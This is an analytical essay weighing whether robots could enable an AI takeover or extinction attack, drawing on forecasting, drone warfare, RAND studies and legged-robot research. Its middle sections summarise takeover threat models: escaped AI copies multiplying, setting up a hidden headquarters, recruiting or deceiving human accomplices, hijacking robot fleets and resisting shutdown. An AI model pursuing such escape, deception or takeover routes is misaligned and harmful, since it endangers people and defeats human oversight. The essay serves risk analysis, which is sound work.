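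Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself expected faster progress than most, and he had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

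METR's tasks mostly involve software, and Todd's figures are about mathematics and the revenue of companies that mainly sell AI for work on a screen. Neither measures how long a robot could work on repairing a pump before it needed help, so they don't show that people who expect robots to improve slowly are making the same mistake.

Better software could still help robots in at least two ways. First, some robots already use general AI models to interpret their surroundings, so a better model can directly improve their navigation. Second, much of robotics research is programming. Developers have to build simulated worlds and decide which behaviour to reward, and Frey and colleagues describe designing those worlds as a "manual and brittle process". An AI that can do more than a day of skilled software work could probably take over a lot of this.

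Cotra also expects AI to learn physical tasks the way it learned mental ones, with general-purpose robots taking on the harder tasks at around the same time. Engineers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with methods specific to each. Then models trained on a very broad range of material learned to program, hold conversations and write essays at around the same time. She would expect robots to take longer if the general-purpose robotics that Google DeepMind has demonstrated stagnated over the next couple of years.

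The main obstacle to this is data. Language models could learn from text that was already on the internet, but to record how a legged robot behaves in a forest, someone has to take one there. Frey and colleagues say that the resulting datasets are still smaller and less varied than those for self-driving cars. Simulation can't fill the whole gap, because it still doesn't reproduce a foot tangled in undergrowth or ground that gives way. The shortage should ease as more robots collect data outdoors, at first with people steering, but that requires customers who want the robots before they work very well.

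### Nineteen years from the mock city

Self-driving cars are the most useful precedent because optimists and sceptics both cite them. Optimists can say that DARPA's races for driverless vehicles were an early sign of what was coming. DARPA's timeline entry *Grand Challenge* credits the races with making fleets of autonomous vehicles "a near certainty for the first quarter of the 21st century", and Waymo now has such fleets.

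The races were a poor guide to when driverless cars would become common, though. In 2015, Boris Sofman, a roboticist who ran a company making autonomous toy cars, told Popular Science that self-driving cars were already better than humans on many of the roads where companies were testing them. In 2026, 19 years after the race through the mock city, most taxis still have drivers. Lee says Waymo's technology basically works, but the company will need years to replace most of those drivers because it takes time to build factories and get regulatory approval.

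An attacker could skip some of this, since its robots would not have to satisfy passengers or keep a licence. Even quite unreliable robots might be good enough for a single strike.

Over a sustained attack, however, failures accumulate. Suppose a robot has a 99 percent chance of getting through each hour without needing a person's help, and nobody comes when it does. The chance that it is still working after a week, or 168 hours, is 0.99^168, which is about 18 percent. If the hourly chance were 99.99 percent, about 98 percent of the robots would last the week. The two kinds of robot might look much the same in an hour-long demonstration, since 99 out of 100 of the less reliable ones would get through it. Lee says people at Waymo found this kind of improvement very hard to predict. It could come from better software, more durable parts or both.

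## The case that an attack would not need walking robots

Sceptics and optimists disagree about when robots will reliably walk, climb and open doors. Other people think this hardly matters, because an attacker could fly over rough ground, take over machines that already have wheels, pay humans to go where robots can't, or use weapons that don't have to chase anyone. If any of these methods worked well enough, rough ground would not protect people.

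### Hundreds of millions of remote workers

Karnofsky makes the general argument in Cold Takes. He assumes that people keep building AI systems that cooperate against humanity, and asks whether those systems could win. He does not try to show that AI systems would want to attack.

Earlier writers mostly relied on superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, imagined an AI that could plan, hack, manipulate people and invent weapons far better than any human. Karnofsky thinks that AI systems no cleverer than skilled people would also be dangerous, because there would be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapts estimates from a report by Cotra, for a system that arrives around 2036. Training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 a second:

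10^30 ÷ 10^14 per second = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population, and more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, so there might soon be billions. The inputs to this estimate are very uncertain, but even if each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would still be 30 million, far more than the number of soldiers in any army.

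Karnofsky compares AI systems without bodies to a planet full of highly skilled people trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The comparison shows well why such systems might not be harmless. But people on another planet would still need somebody or something on Earth to act for them.

The AI systems would also need to stop humans from switching off their servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would be a real problem, since people could attack the few places that held most of the servers. The systems would need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. A human ally could rent it, and the authorities might see nothing odd about it. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries.

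Keeping human-level AI scarce might not do much to prevent an attack either. One escaped copy could recruit a few people, rent computers through them and run more copies of itself. Carl Shulman, whom Karnofsky quotes, describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

One objection is that other AI systems would defend humanity. Karnofsky replies that this protection disappears if the systems side with each other. Even slightly different goals could make them rivals instead, but Karnofsky leaves the question of their goals for other essays.

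Once the headquarters exists, Karnofsky expects AI systems to set up manufacturing robots that build military equipment, and perhaps to get human factories to make robots with hidden back doors. In his argument, the early stages don't need walking robots, but someone still has to assemble the weapons. With the robots of late 2026, people would have to do most of that work.

### Accomplices

People can already climb stairs, open doors and change batteries. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit them through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment after a takeover. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) adds that an AI might hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people with the money. Many of them might never learn who they were working for. For example, a police officer who sees an arrest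 warrant on a screen will usually make the arrest without asking who entered it.

The Observatory also argues that an attacker would not have to kill very many people. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory points out that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects, and that an AI that had taken control could decide later what to do with the survivors.

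The Rotterdam example is weaker than it looks, because the bombing came during a ground invasion. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it. An AI that threatened cities would need weapons that people believed it could use, and then something like a police force. It could try to use the existing police, but they would have to keep obeying it.

Accomplices might also go to the authorities. If an AI had 1,000 of them, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given month, the chance that at least one would do so that month is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The AI could lower the risk by giving each person a small, innocent-looking job, but this would work better for renting a warehouse than for an open war, when nuclear-armed governments might be looking for the people involved.

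### Drones

Flying drones already cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. In *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, Rushton (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September. Drones accounted for 32,739 of them, or about 70 percent. The Defence Ministry puts the number killed or wounded by drones from January to late October at 302,000, about 1,000 a day.

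These are one side's figures, and Ukrainian units have a reason to claim as many hits as they can, because hits earn them points that they exchange for more drones and other equipment. But the ministry says it has video of each hit, and Rushton writes that drones cause the vast majority of casualties on both sides. Drones can easily find and kill people on muddy ground as well as dry, in a zone that now reaches 20 kilometres, and tanks have become rare near the front.

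But Russia's army was still fighting after ten months of these losses. At 1,000 people a day, an attacker would need about 22,000 years to reach eight billion. Unarmed civilians would be much easier to hit than dispersed soldiers, and a bigger attacker could use more drones. Still, to finish within a year at the Ukrainian rate, it would need about 22,000 times Ukraine's drone forces, including crews and factories.

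Small drones need a lot of work from their crews. A battery-powered one usually flies for well under an hour and carries a few kilograms at most. Many attack drones destroy themselves when they hit something, so people have to build a replacement, take it to the front, arm it and launch it. Larger drones can fly much further, and one reportedly struck Omsk, about 2,500 kilometres from Ukraine, in October. But larger drones need more fuel and bigger launch sites, which are easier for an enemy to find. Drones of any size are also better at keeping people indoors than at finding them inside buildings.

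AI is taking over piloting faster than any other part of the work. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) explains that both armies use drones that can navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them. McAuliffe, an expert on weapons technology, writes that drones that choose their own targets do not yet dominate the battlefield, but that a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of them is plausible within a few years.

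More than 200 Ukrainian companies are working on drones that use AI, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026). Army units can choose from 46 such products on a state marketplace, and the Defence Ministry wants to put machine vision and AI on every drone at the front. Some of the software works out the drone's position from the terrain and landmarks below, without satellite signals. This weakens one of the sceptics' main arguments, because jamming has much less effect on a drone that can navigate and finish an attack by itself.

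УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) reports that AI cannot yet fully replace a drone's operator. In June, Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian article relaying reporting by New Scientist, described the first killing of soldiers by fully autonomous drones. The manufacturer that supplied the technology called the attack a test. Even if such attacks became routine, the drones would need no pilot but would still need people to build, charge, arm and launch them.

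### Other people's machines

An attacker with no robots might take control of someone else's. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". These robots include self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots. Cotra's argument that better software could quickly improve robots depends on companies being able to update whole fleets at once. An intruder who got into the update system could also change a whole fleet at once.

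Vermeer and colleagues are warning more about the near future than about 2026. They mainly worry about an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, combined with robots that move and handle objects well. They think a lone criminal with hijacked robots might cause one mass-casualty event, and an organised group might cause several. They think only states could wage general warfare, although an AI acting on its own might also be able to coordinate large-scale attacks.

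In one example, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity. If robots had taken over much of the repair work by then, there might be too few trained people to rebuild. Such a strike would do terrible damage, but the attacker would need more machines to continue the attack into a second week.

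Even if a machine were easy to hijack, it would have the same physical limits as before. A robotaxi could hit people or block a road, but it couldn't follow anyone up stairs. It would also need charging, and its owner's staff would be unlikely to plug it in once they knew what it had done. Once its battery ran out, it could at most block a junction, as Waymo's stalled cars did during the San Francisco power cut.

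Vermeer and colleagues think companies could reduce the risks of hijacking by properly applying established security practices. They also favour specialised robots, which makes sense because a hijacked floor cleaner can't do much. But a government with power over the manufacturer might not have to break in, and Vermeer and colleagues point out that many of the leading makers of humanoids are in China.

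A hijacking's success would depend on how quickly people found the affected machines and shut them down. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a relevant exercise, which RAND ran four times with different participants playing the US president's senior national security advisers. They first learned of a massive cyberattack whose source was unknown. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents also controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems.

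Many participants thought the government's current capabilities would be insufficient and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and switching off compromised machines, and said the United States did not have one. They also preferred very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so uncertainty about the culprit could delay the response.

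The exercise can't show that an AI could take over so many systems, because its designers wrote the takeover into the scenario. It is better evidence that people might be slow to shut down the right ones. A hijacker might therefore keep control of its machines longer than their owners would expect, but probably not longer than their batteries or fuel would last without somebody's help.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

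An attack with pathogens or nuclear weapons wouldn't depend on robots that can catch people. Vermeer's list of four requirements comes from *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study RAND published in May 2025. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

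The team looked at three routes to extinction. It judged that nuclear war would probably not cause it, even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. People live in too many places, there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team worried more about pathogens. It could not establish that they were a likely extinction risk, but it could not rule this out. The attacker's main difficulty is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after many of the people who kept its computers running had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's statement that an AI would need either human assistance or "generally capable robotics" to act physically.

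The third route was to heat the planet deliberately with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The team concluded that this could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable, which might disprove the hypothesis. But it was not clear how AI would help, and someone would have to run a huge chemical industry while hiding its purpose.

Combining the routes would make extinction more likely, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Still, the team thought that none of this could happen by accident and that any attacker would have to overcome major constraints.

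The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to confine itself to the three methods RAND had thought of, and it doubts that people can predict the plans of something much smarter than they are. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have covered every possibility, but it also applies to the Observatory's own scenarios. The Observatory acknowledges that these scenarios are speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove them.

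A reader of the Observatory's reply objected that it had unfairly changed the question from extinction to loss of control. The Observatory answered that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction whenever it liked. The reader also thought RAND was probably wrong that robots needed much more development for the pathogen route, because drones may already be good enough.

### Starting a catastrophe and outliving it

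RAND and the Observatory partly address different questions. RAND gives good reasons to think killing everyone would be very hard, while the Observatory is right that defeating organised resistance might take far fewer deaths. To do without people altogether, an AI would also have to keep itself running afterwards.

Some writers on AI risk have tried to work out how an AI could attack humanity without superintelligence or microscopic self-copying machines. In their scenario, the AI secretly takes over a country, spends perhaps a year building robots that build more robots, and only then attacks the rest of humanity. It kills people with drones and other weapons. Humanoid robots operate machinery designed for people but do not fight.

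The construction period would be the riskiest for the AI. Its robots would eventually have to do the work of something like the whole world economy, and other countries might notice and bomb them before they were ready.

One reply is that the AI would not need to hide. If robots could run factories and data centres more cheaply than people, companies would buy them, and the robot economy could grow openly until people depended on it too much to switch it off. This seems more plausible than a secret industrial revolution, but it requires robots good enough for companies to want them in those jobs, which returns to the dispute between Cotra and Lee.

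Others suggest an AI could attack sooner and rebuild from the ruins, starting with a few robots, some rooftop solar panels and whatever parts it could scavenge. Sceptics answer that the first robots would probably wear out before they could make the most difficult components, such as computer chips, and that each generation built from scrap might be worse than the last. A thousand surviving robots would have a better chance than one. The AI could also spare some people and force or pay them to work, but then humanity would not be extinct.

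An attacker that did not care about its own survival could ignore all of this. So an AI may not need robots to start a catastrophe, but it would need them to survive one that left no people to work for it. Those robots would have to work on rough ground, even if they never had to win a battle there. For example, they would have to reach and repair a power line that a storm had brought down in a forest.

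## How well legged robots cross rough ground

In 2026, legged robots climbed walls almost as high as themselves and walked mountain paths at a hiker's pace. People steered them, and few teams counted how often their robots fell. In a sustained attack, how often robots fall would matter as much as what they can climb. A team can spend an afternoon retrieving a robot that tips into a ravine during a demonstration, but a robot that does so while chasing people into the hills is probably lost.

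### Balance and the capture point

Early walking robots always kept their centre of mass above their support polygon, the shape their feet mark out on the ground, so they had to move slowly. Frey and colleagues describe how engineers later relaxed this rule, partly by treating the robot as an upside-down pendulum, with all its weight at the top of a light leg that pivots at the foot.

A moving robot needs a rule that includes its speed. Someone who has just taken a shove in the back may still have their weight over their feet, but they will fall unless they step forward. The spot where they have to step is the capture point. For a pendulum whose weight stays at a constant height h, it lies at

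capture point = x + v/ω, where ω = √(g/h)

Here x is the position of the centre of mass along the ground, v is its speed, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The formula follows from how such a pendulum falls. The weight accelerates away from the foot at ω² times the horizontal distance between them, and comes to rest above the foot only if the foot is at the capture point. If the foot lands short of that point, the robot carries on over it and falls forwards, and if it lands too far ahead, the robot stops before it is over the foot and tips back.

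For a robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, about as high as an adult's, ω is √(9.8/0.9), or 3.3 per second. A shove that adds 0.5 metres per second moves the capture point by 0.5/3.3, or about 0.15 metres, so the robot has to land its foot that much further ahead.

Foot placement also has to be accurate, because in this model the distance between the foot and the capture point doubles every 0.21 seconds. A foot that lands 5 centimetres short is in effect 10 centimetres short a fifth of a second later. The robot can correct a small error by pressing down with its toes or heel, but only while the capture point is still under the sole. After that it needs another, longer step, and on broken ground there may be nowhere to put the foot.

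A robot can also fall because its foot slips. To stop the body, the foot has to push against the ground. If the foot is 15 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass, which is 90 centimetres up, the horizontal push is 0.15/0.9 of the robot's weight, so the coefficient of friction has to be at least 0.17. Dry rock and concrete provide several times that. Wet ice may provide less than 0.17, and then the foot slides forwards and the body falls behind it. A loose stone can also carry the foot forwards by rolling under it.

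Quadrupeds have more legs to recover with than bipeds, but less time to recover because they are lower. When the centre of mass is 0.45 metres above the ground, balance errors double every 0.15 seconds. A locomotion policy that runs 50 times a second can respond about seven times in that interval.

### How developers train a walking program

Many teams now train robots to make these corrections through reinforcement learning in simulation. In *PointWalker*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for the X30, a 55-kilogram quadruped from the Chinese company Deep Robotics, where some of the team work. They ran 8,192 simulated copies of the robot at once for about 50 hours on four graphics cards. Each copy had to cross a patch of stairs, slopes, gaps or other terrain. A copy that got more than halfway moved to a harder patch, and one that fell well short moved to an easier one.

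In every cycle, the training program scores what the robot has just done. One term rewards the robot for matching the speed it has received as a command:

score = e^(−4 × error²)

A perfect match scores 1, and an error of half a metre per second scores 0.37. Other terms subtract points for sliding feet, stumbles, hard landings, wasted energy and feet that overhang an edge. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy, and the cycle repeats.

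A robot can learn the wrong behaviour if its training score is badly designed. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiking in the Wild* that a humanoid training with random speed commands may learn to spin on the spot instead of crossing the obstacle. They fixed this by sending each simulated robot towards a flat patch of ground that it could reach.

Because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, Li and colleagues randomly varied the simulated friction coefficient from 0.3 to 1.2, the strength of the motors by up to 15 percent either way, and the motors' response delay from 0 to 28 milliseconds. They also varied the robot's mass from 10 kilograms below normal to 50 kilograms above. The hope is that the real X30 will behave like one more variant. However, according to Frey and colleagues, a policy trained this way learns an average way of walking that is not ideal for any particular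 robot or place. Training within these ranges also doesn't guarantee that the robot can handle conditions outside them. Ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, for example, would be far more slippery than any surface in the X30's training.

Training often uses two policies, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets information that no real robot has, such as the exact shape of the ground, which makes learning much easier. The student gets only what the robot's sensors would supply. As the student practises, the teacher computes the action it would take in the same position, and the student learns to match that action.

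But copying alone can fail to teach the most important part of a movement. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour*, used teachers and a student to train a humanoid to climb. At a simulated obstacle 76 centimetres high, a student that only copied put its hands in the right place but did not pull hard enough to lift its body. This pull lasts only a few cycles, so making it slightly too weak barely affected the copying score. The student got over in 3 percent of trials at a slow walk, compared with 95 percent for one that also learned by trial and error.

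Finally, the developers load the policy onto the robot, usually without any further training. The loss of performance between the simulation and the physical machine is called the sim-to-real gap. Because of this gap, even a near-perfect score in simulation is poor evidence that a robot will stay on its feet. Zhu and colleagues tested the Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.3 metres tall. Policies tend to produce short steps because these take less effort, but the steps often end on the edge of a stair or gap. The foot stays in place under the simulator's simplified physics, but a real foot slips off. Without special training about edges, the robot crossed a deep gap in 99.94 percent of simulated attempts but only three out of ten real ones. When the team penalised steps near edges, the simulated score hardly changed, but the real one rose to eight out of ten.

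Cameras add to the problem because simulated depth images are clean, whereas real ones are noisy and have holes. *ViSiR-Parkour* (Wang, Pashangpour and colleagues, 2026) compared two remedies on a Unitree A2 quadruped, each in 60 runs over 12 kinds of terrain. When the policy was trained on artificially degraded images, the robot finished 55 percent of the runs. When the policy was trained on clean images and a neural network produced equally clean ones from the real cameras, the robot finished 88 percent.

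### Walking blind and walking from a map

A robot can also walk without cameras or lidar, using a blind policy that relies only on joint and motion sensors. The robot detects a step by hitting it, then adjusts. Darkness, fog and dirty lenses don't affect it. This works surprisingly well where the robot can detect the terrain by touch, but it can't detect the far side of a gap that way.

Other robots map the height of the ground in small squares, as ROAM does. The method in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (Zhang, Klemm and colleagues, 2026) also estimates how uncertain each height is. When a new camera frame disagrees with the map, the more certain estimate is more likely to be kept. A new estimate with half the variance of the old one replaces it two times out of three. With this map, a four-legged ANYmal-D crossed a parkour course at up to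 2 metres per second without having trained on it. A two-legged TRON1 using the same method climbed 48 centimetres.

A robot's map can be wrong because the robot loses track of its exact position, which shifts the whole map, or because it cannot see behind things. On one unfamiliar course in Zhang and colleagues' simulations, most failures came when the robot tried to climb obstacles, which it could mistake for higher platforms when parts of them were hidden. A map with one height per square also cannot represent an open steel grating, which is mostly holes.

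Li and colleagues avoided maps for this reason and fed the policy the raw points from four lidars. They then compared the approaches in simulation, at the hardest terrain settings, with 200 runs for each figure. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded:

| Terrain | Blind | Height map | Raw lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 82.6 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| Slopes | 84.1 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
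| Gaps | 18.5 | 82.4 | 86.1 |
| Stepping stones | 6.4 | 75.8 | 83.8 |
| Balance beams | 11.7 | 89.1 | 92.7 |

These results are simulated, so the differences between columns are more informative than the percentages. Sight helps relatively little on stairs and slopes, but a blind robot would be nearly useless on surfaces with holes, such as a damaged bridge. People under attack might therefore try to blind the robots. That could be difficult, because the X30 still got over stairs, a platform and a slope after the team had covered two of its four lidars.

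### What robots crossed in 2026

Walls offer less protection against humanoids than they used to. Wu and colleagues' G1 humanoid climbed a 1.25-metre wall, 96 percent of its own height, in 2.67 seconds, about as fast as the human athlete they compared it with. It vaulted a lower obstacle at a peak speed of 3.4 metres per second and ran courses of up to a minute. When the team moved several obstacles by about half a metre during one course, the robot adjusted its approach. A person supplied the direction and speed, but the robot decided whether to step over, climb or vault.

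The camera had a short range and a narrow view, so at speed the robot sometimes had to commit to a move before it could see an obstacle properly. The robot's hands were also too weak for tests of climbs that involve gripping edges or bars, so a tall fence would probably have stopped it.

Zhu and colleagues' version of the same robot ran at up to 2.5 metres per second, a jogging pace, and managed platforms 32 centimetres high and gaps of 50 centimetres. But it used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and had to stand still to switch between them. A person steered it by remote control. In what the team calls a long-duration test, it walked over staircases and flat ground without falling for four minutes, which is about 1/2,500 of a week.

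Quadrupeds handled harder terrain. Li and colleagues' X30 crossed a 0.8-metre gap, climbed onto a 0.8-metre-high platform, and went up industrial grating stairs at 45 degrees with 50 kilograms on its back. The team used overhead fall protection in the indoor tests. It may not have helped the robot balance, but a mistake would have done less damage than it would outdoors.

The mountain test was more realistic. A person steered the X30 as it carried 25 kilograms of cargo along a 2.5-kilometre route over rock slopes, leaf litter and stone steps, climbing 200 metres. It took about 46 minutes, compared with the 50 minutes estimated by Naismith's rule, which hikers use to predict walking times. This robot could therefore keep up with a person walking on a dry path for under an hour.

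In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, the South Korean researchers Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a quadruped called KAIST HOUND over 1.1 kilometres of a university campus and 340 metres of forest. South Korea's Agency for Defense Development helped to fund the work. The robot switched between two gaits, usually trotting on irregular ground and bounding over logs or at higher speeds. It reached its headline speed of 6 metres per second only for an instant, just before landing from a jump down three steps.

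During the HOUND trials, a leg broke while the robot was walking, which had never happened in training. The policy changed the forces in the damaged leg, and the robot kept its balance. Hard landings also jolted the lidar at more than ten times the acceleration of gravity, and sometimes it stopped working altogether. Engineers had to add a 3D-printed shock absorber to solve this.

### Where robots turned back

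In July 2022 and July 2023, De Benedittis, Di Lorenzo and colleagues took an ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, to the Italian Alps to photograph rare plants on scree, which is loose, broken rock on a mountainside (*Botany Meets Robotics in Alpine Scree Monitoring*, 2025). An operator drove the robot to each site, and it then walked by itself around a plot a few metres across.

The robot walked blind. On two of the days it covered about 1.2 and 1.8 kilometres, on slopes of up to about 30 degrees, with stones visibly shifting under its feet. The team measured this as

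slippage = distance the feet slide while touching the ground ÷ distance the body travels

Power use hardly changed between plots, even when the slope and slippage did. This suggests that the policy handled the loose stones without making the robot work much harder.

But the team left out some plots because the blocks were too large or unstable. They also decided not to take the robot to the top of a glacier, where steep slopes, narrow passages, snow and ice might have damaged it. They had chosen July partly because there would be no snow, but long climbs in direct sun or at temperatures above 25 degrees overheated the motors.

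De Benedittis and colleagues nevertheless conclude that commercial legged robots are "operationally ready" for scree. That conclusion is reasonable for a survey, because botanists can pick another plot when one looks dangerous. An attacker would have less choice, since people hiding from robots would look for the places the botanists avoided.

Some of these limits have since eased. The newer ANYmal D has better cooling, and the X30 climbed natural slopes of 30 to 40 degrees. Snow and ice remain harder to overcome. Better vision can help a robot avoid an icy patch, but it does not improve the foot's grip. Spikes might, as they do for people, although developers would then need to train the policy to use them.

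Poor light hampers only some robots. Wang and colleagues warn that large changes in lighting can cause errors in their A2's depth estimates, and suggest fitting the robot with a light. Lidar supplies its own light, so a robot like the X30 should be able to detect the shape of the ground at night. Darkness would give some protection from the cheaper camera-based robots, but people could not rely on it.

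Vegetation and soft ground are harder problems because simulators reproduce them badly. Most training software treats the robot and the ground as rigid objects that touch at a few points. But a bramble's tangled, flexible stems tighten when the robot pulls, and mud changes shape underfoot and then grips the leg. Robots can sometimes cope with difficult surfaces, though a sandy path is much easier than a bog. The X30 walked steadily on gravel and sand without having trained on either, and HOUND crossed a forest floor covered in leaves and roots.

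Unfamiliar terrain causes trouble even when it is solid. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the A2 succeeded in 87 percent of runs on the kinds of terrain it had trained on and 53 percent on new ones. When two new kinds followed each other, with a gap or a change in height between them, it succeeded in only 38 percent. Training on more kinds of terrain may be a simple, if laborious, remedy. The team trained versions of the policy on 9, 18 and 37 kinds, and results on unfamiliar ground improved with each increase.

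Engineers cannot prove in advance that a walking robot will stay upright, although they have mathematical methods for trying. One method works out all the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure, so that a controller can keep the robot out of them. But engineers first have to define which states are safe, which Frey and colleagues say is difficult when the robot sees only part of its surroundings and the ground behaves in complicated ways. Robots can therefore do much more than engineers can guarantee. An attacker could not calculate its losses in advance and would have to estimate them by sending robots over similar ground and counting how many came back.

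### Demonstrations and failure rates

Only a few of these teams measured how often their physical robots failed. Without a failure rate, a demonstration shows only that a robot can do something at least once. Wu and colleagues' main results include success rates for simulated climbs but not for real ones. Li and colleagues describe what the X30 crossed but don't give the number of attempts.

In a filmed case study in *ViSiR-Parkour*, Wang and colleagues' robot jumped a one-metre gap between two sections of a bench, but in the measured trials it failed to cross gaps two times out of five. Someone who saw only the film would probably overestimate the robot's ability.

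Even the measured rates are imprecise, because there were few trials. Zhu and colleagues' G1 climbed stairs ten times out of ten, but a robot that failed one time in four would still do that about 6 percent of the time. Similarly, a robot that fell once a kilometre on average would complete a 2.5-kilometre route without a fall about 8 percent of the time. That fall rate is acceptable for a demonstration, especially if the team can try again the next day, but it would be hopeless for an army.

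In a better field test, someone who wants the robots to fail would choose the course. It would include wet scree, snow, mud, thick undergrowth and a stretch at night, and the developers would not see it beforehand. People could steer the robots, because route-finding is a separate question, and could change their batteries, but could not otherwise touch them. The organisers would count falls, recoveries and robots that stayed down or stuck, and publish the results of every run.

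The organisers of such a test would need about 300 kilometres without a single stranding to be 95 percent confident that robots get stranded less than once every 100 kilometres. Ten robots could cover that distance by walking 30 kilometres each. In an attack that required a 30-kilometre march through the hills, about 74 percent of the robots would complete it if they got stranded once every 100 kilometres on average, but only about 5 percent would if they got stranded once every 10 kilometres.

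## How well robots find their way without human help

A robot that can climb a rocky slope may still choose a route that leads into a lake. In most of the rough-ground demonstrations of 2026, a person with a remote control decided where the robot should go. Robots attacking without that help would have to choose their own routes and find people who were trying to hide.

### Why shape is not enough

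Lidar and depth cameras measure the shape of the ground, which can be a misleading guide to where a robot can walk. A calm lake can look like flat ground. Dense, tall grass reflects laser light much as a wall does, so a robot may take a long detour around a meadow it could have walked through.

Ordinary cameras also capture colour and texture. But as Li, Li and colleagues explain in *KiVi* (2025), reflections often cause a robot to misread the terrain, and leaves in front of the camera can make it move erratically. Their small quadruped kept walking by feel with its camera completely covered, but walking blind doesn't help a robot choose a route.

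Engineers use the term traversability estimation for scoring each patch of ground by how easily a particular robot could cross it. A planning program then uses the scores to look for the best route. Frey and colleagues point out that the score must account for the robot's body and walking program as well as the ground. For example, a quadruped can climb stairs that would stop a delivery robot on wheels.

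Listing the kinds of ground and obstacle a robot might meet, and giving each a fixed risk, is simple but works badly in unfamiliar places. Miki and colleagues tested a list of 55 kinds on 372 simulated scenes. They scored each resulting risk map against the correct one by dividing the area the two maps shared by the total area they covered. The fixed list scored 0.67, while a vision-language model that chose new labels and risks for each scene scored 0.83.

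### From a picture to a footstep

The team's ROAM system relies on a model of this kind, but a person first has to set the route by clicking a few points on a satellite image. A route-planning server joins these points along Swiss hiking paths and places a waypoint every two to five metres. The robot aims for a point on this route about eight metres ahead and works out for itself how to get there.

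For each thing it names, the vision-language model estimates the risk, whether the robot can step on it, and whether the robot should prefer to walk there. Grass beside a trail, for example, might be fairly safe to step on but not preferred. The model also writes a short note about the situation and receives its last three notes with the next picture. When the team tested it without these notes, it reacted to a warning sign but went back to its usual scores soon after the sign left the picture.

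A faster program, called a segmentation model, then finds each named thing in the picture. Language models did badly when the team asked them to draw paths themselves, so ROAM uses other programs for all such spatial work.

In training, the navigation policy lost points for crossing risky ground. To keep the robot on trails, the software represents less preferred ground as higher than it is, so the grass beside a path resembles a ledge. It does this only while the robot is on the path, so a robot already on the grass can carry on. This helped when the team blocked a path with barriers, and the robot went round them, cut across the grass and rejoined the route.

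The locomotion policy lost points whenever a foot touched ground marked as unsafe. On the real robot, those markings come from the vision-language model, so a sign the model reads can change where the robot steps.

### Two hikes in the Alps

The longer hike started at Gornergrat station near Zermatt, more than 3,000 metres above sea level, and ended at a cable car station 1,220 metres lower. The robot walked 10.1 kilometres over gravel, small rocks, grassy forest trails and asphalt. It operated without human control 96.7 percent of the time.

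The robot needed two major interventions, both at construction sites. At the first, a fence blocked the path. The vision-language model correctly identified the fence and rated it high-risk, but the segmentation model failed to detect it, and the robot walked into it. An operator had to guide the robot through a narrow detour, where it stalled several times. At the second site, large rocks blocked the old path, and a new one ran 10 to 20 metres to the side. The segmentation model could not distinguish the new path from the rubble around it, and the robot headed towards a cliff until the operator intervened.

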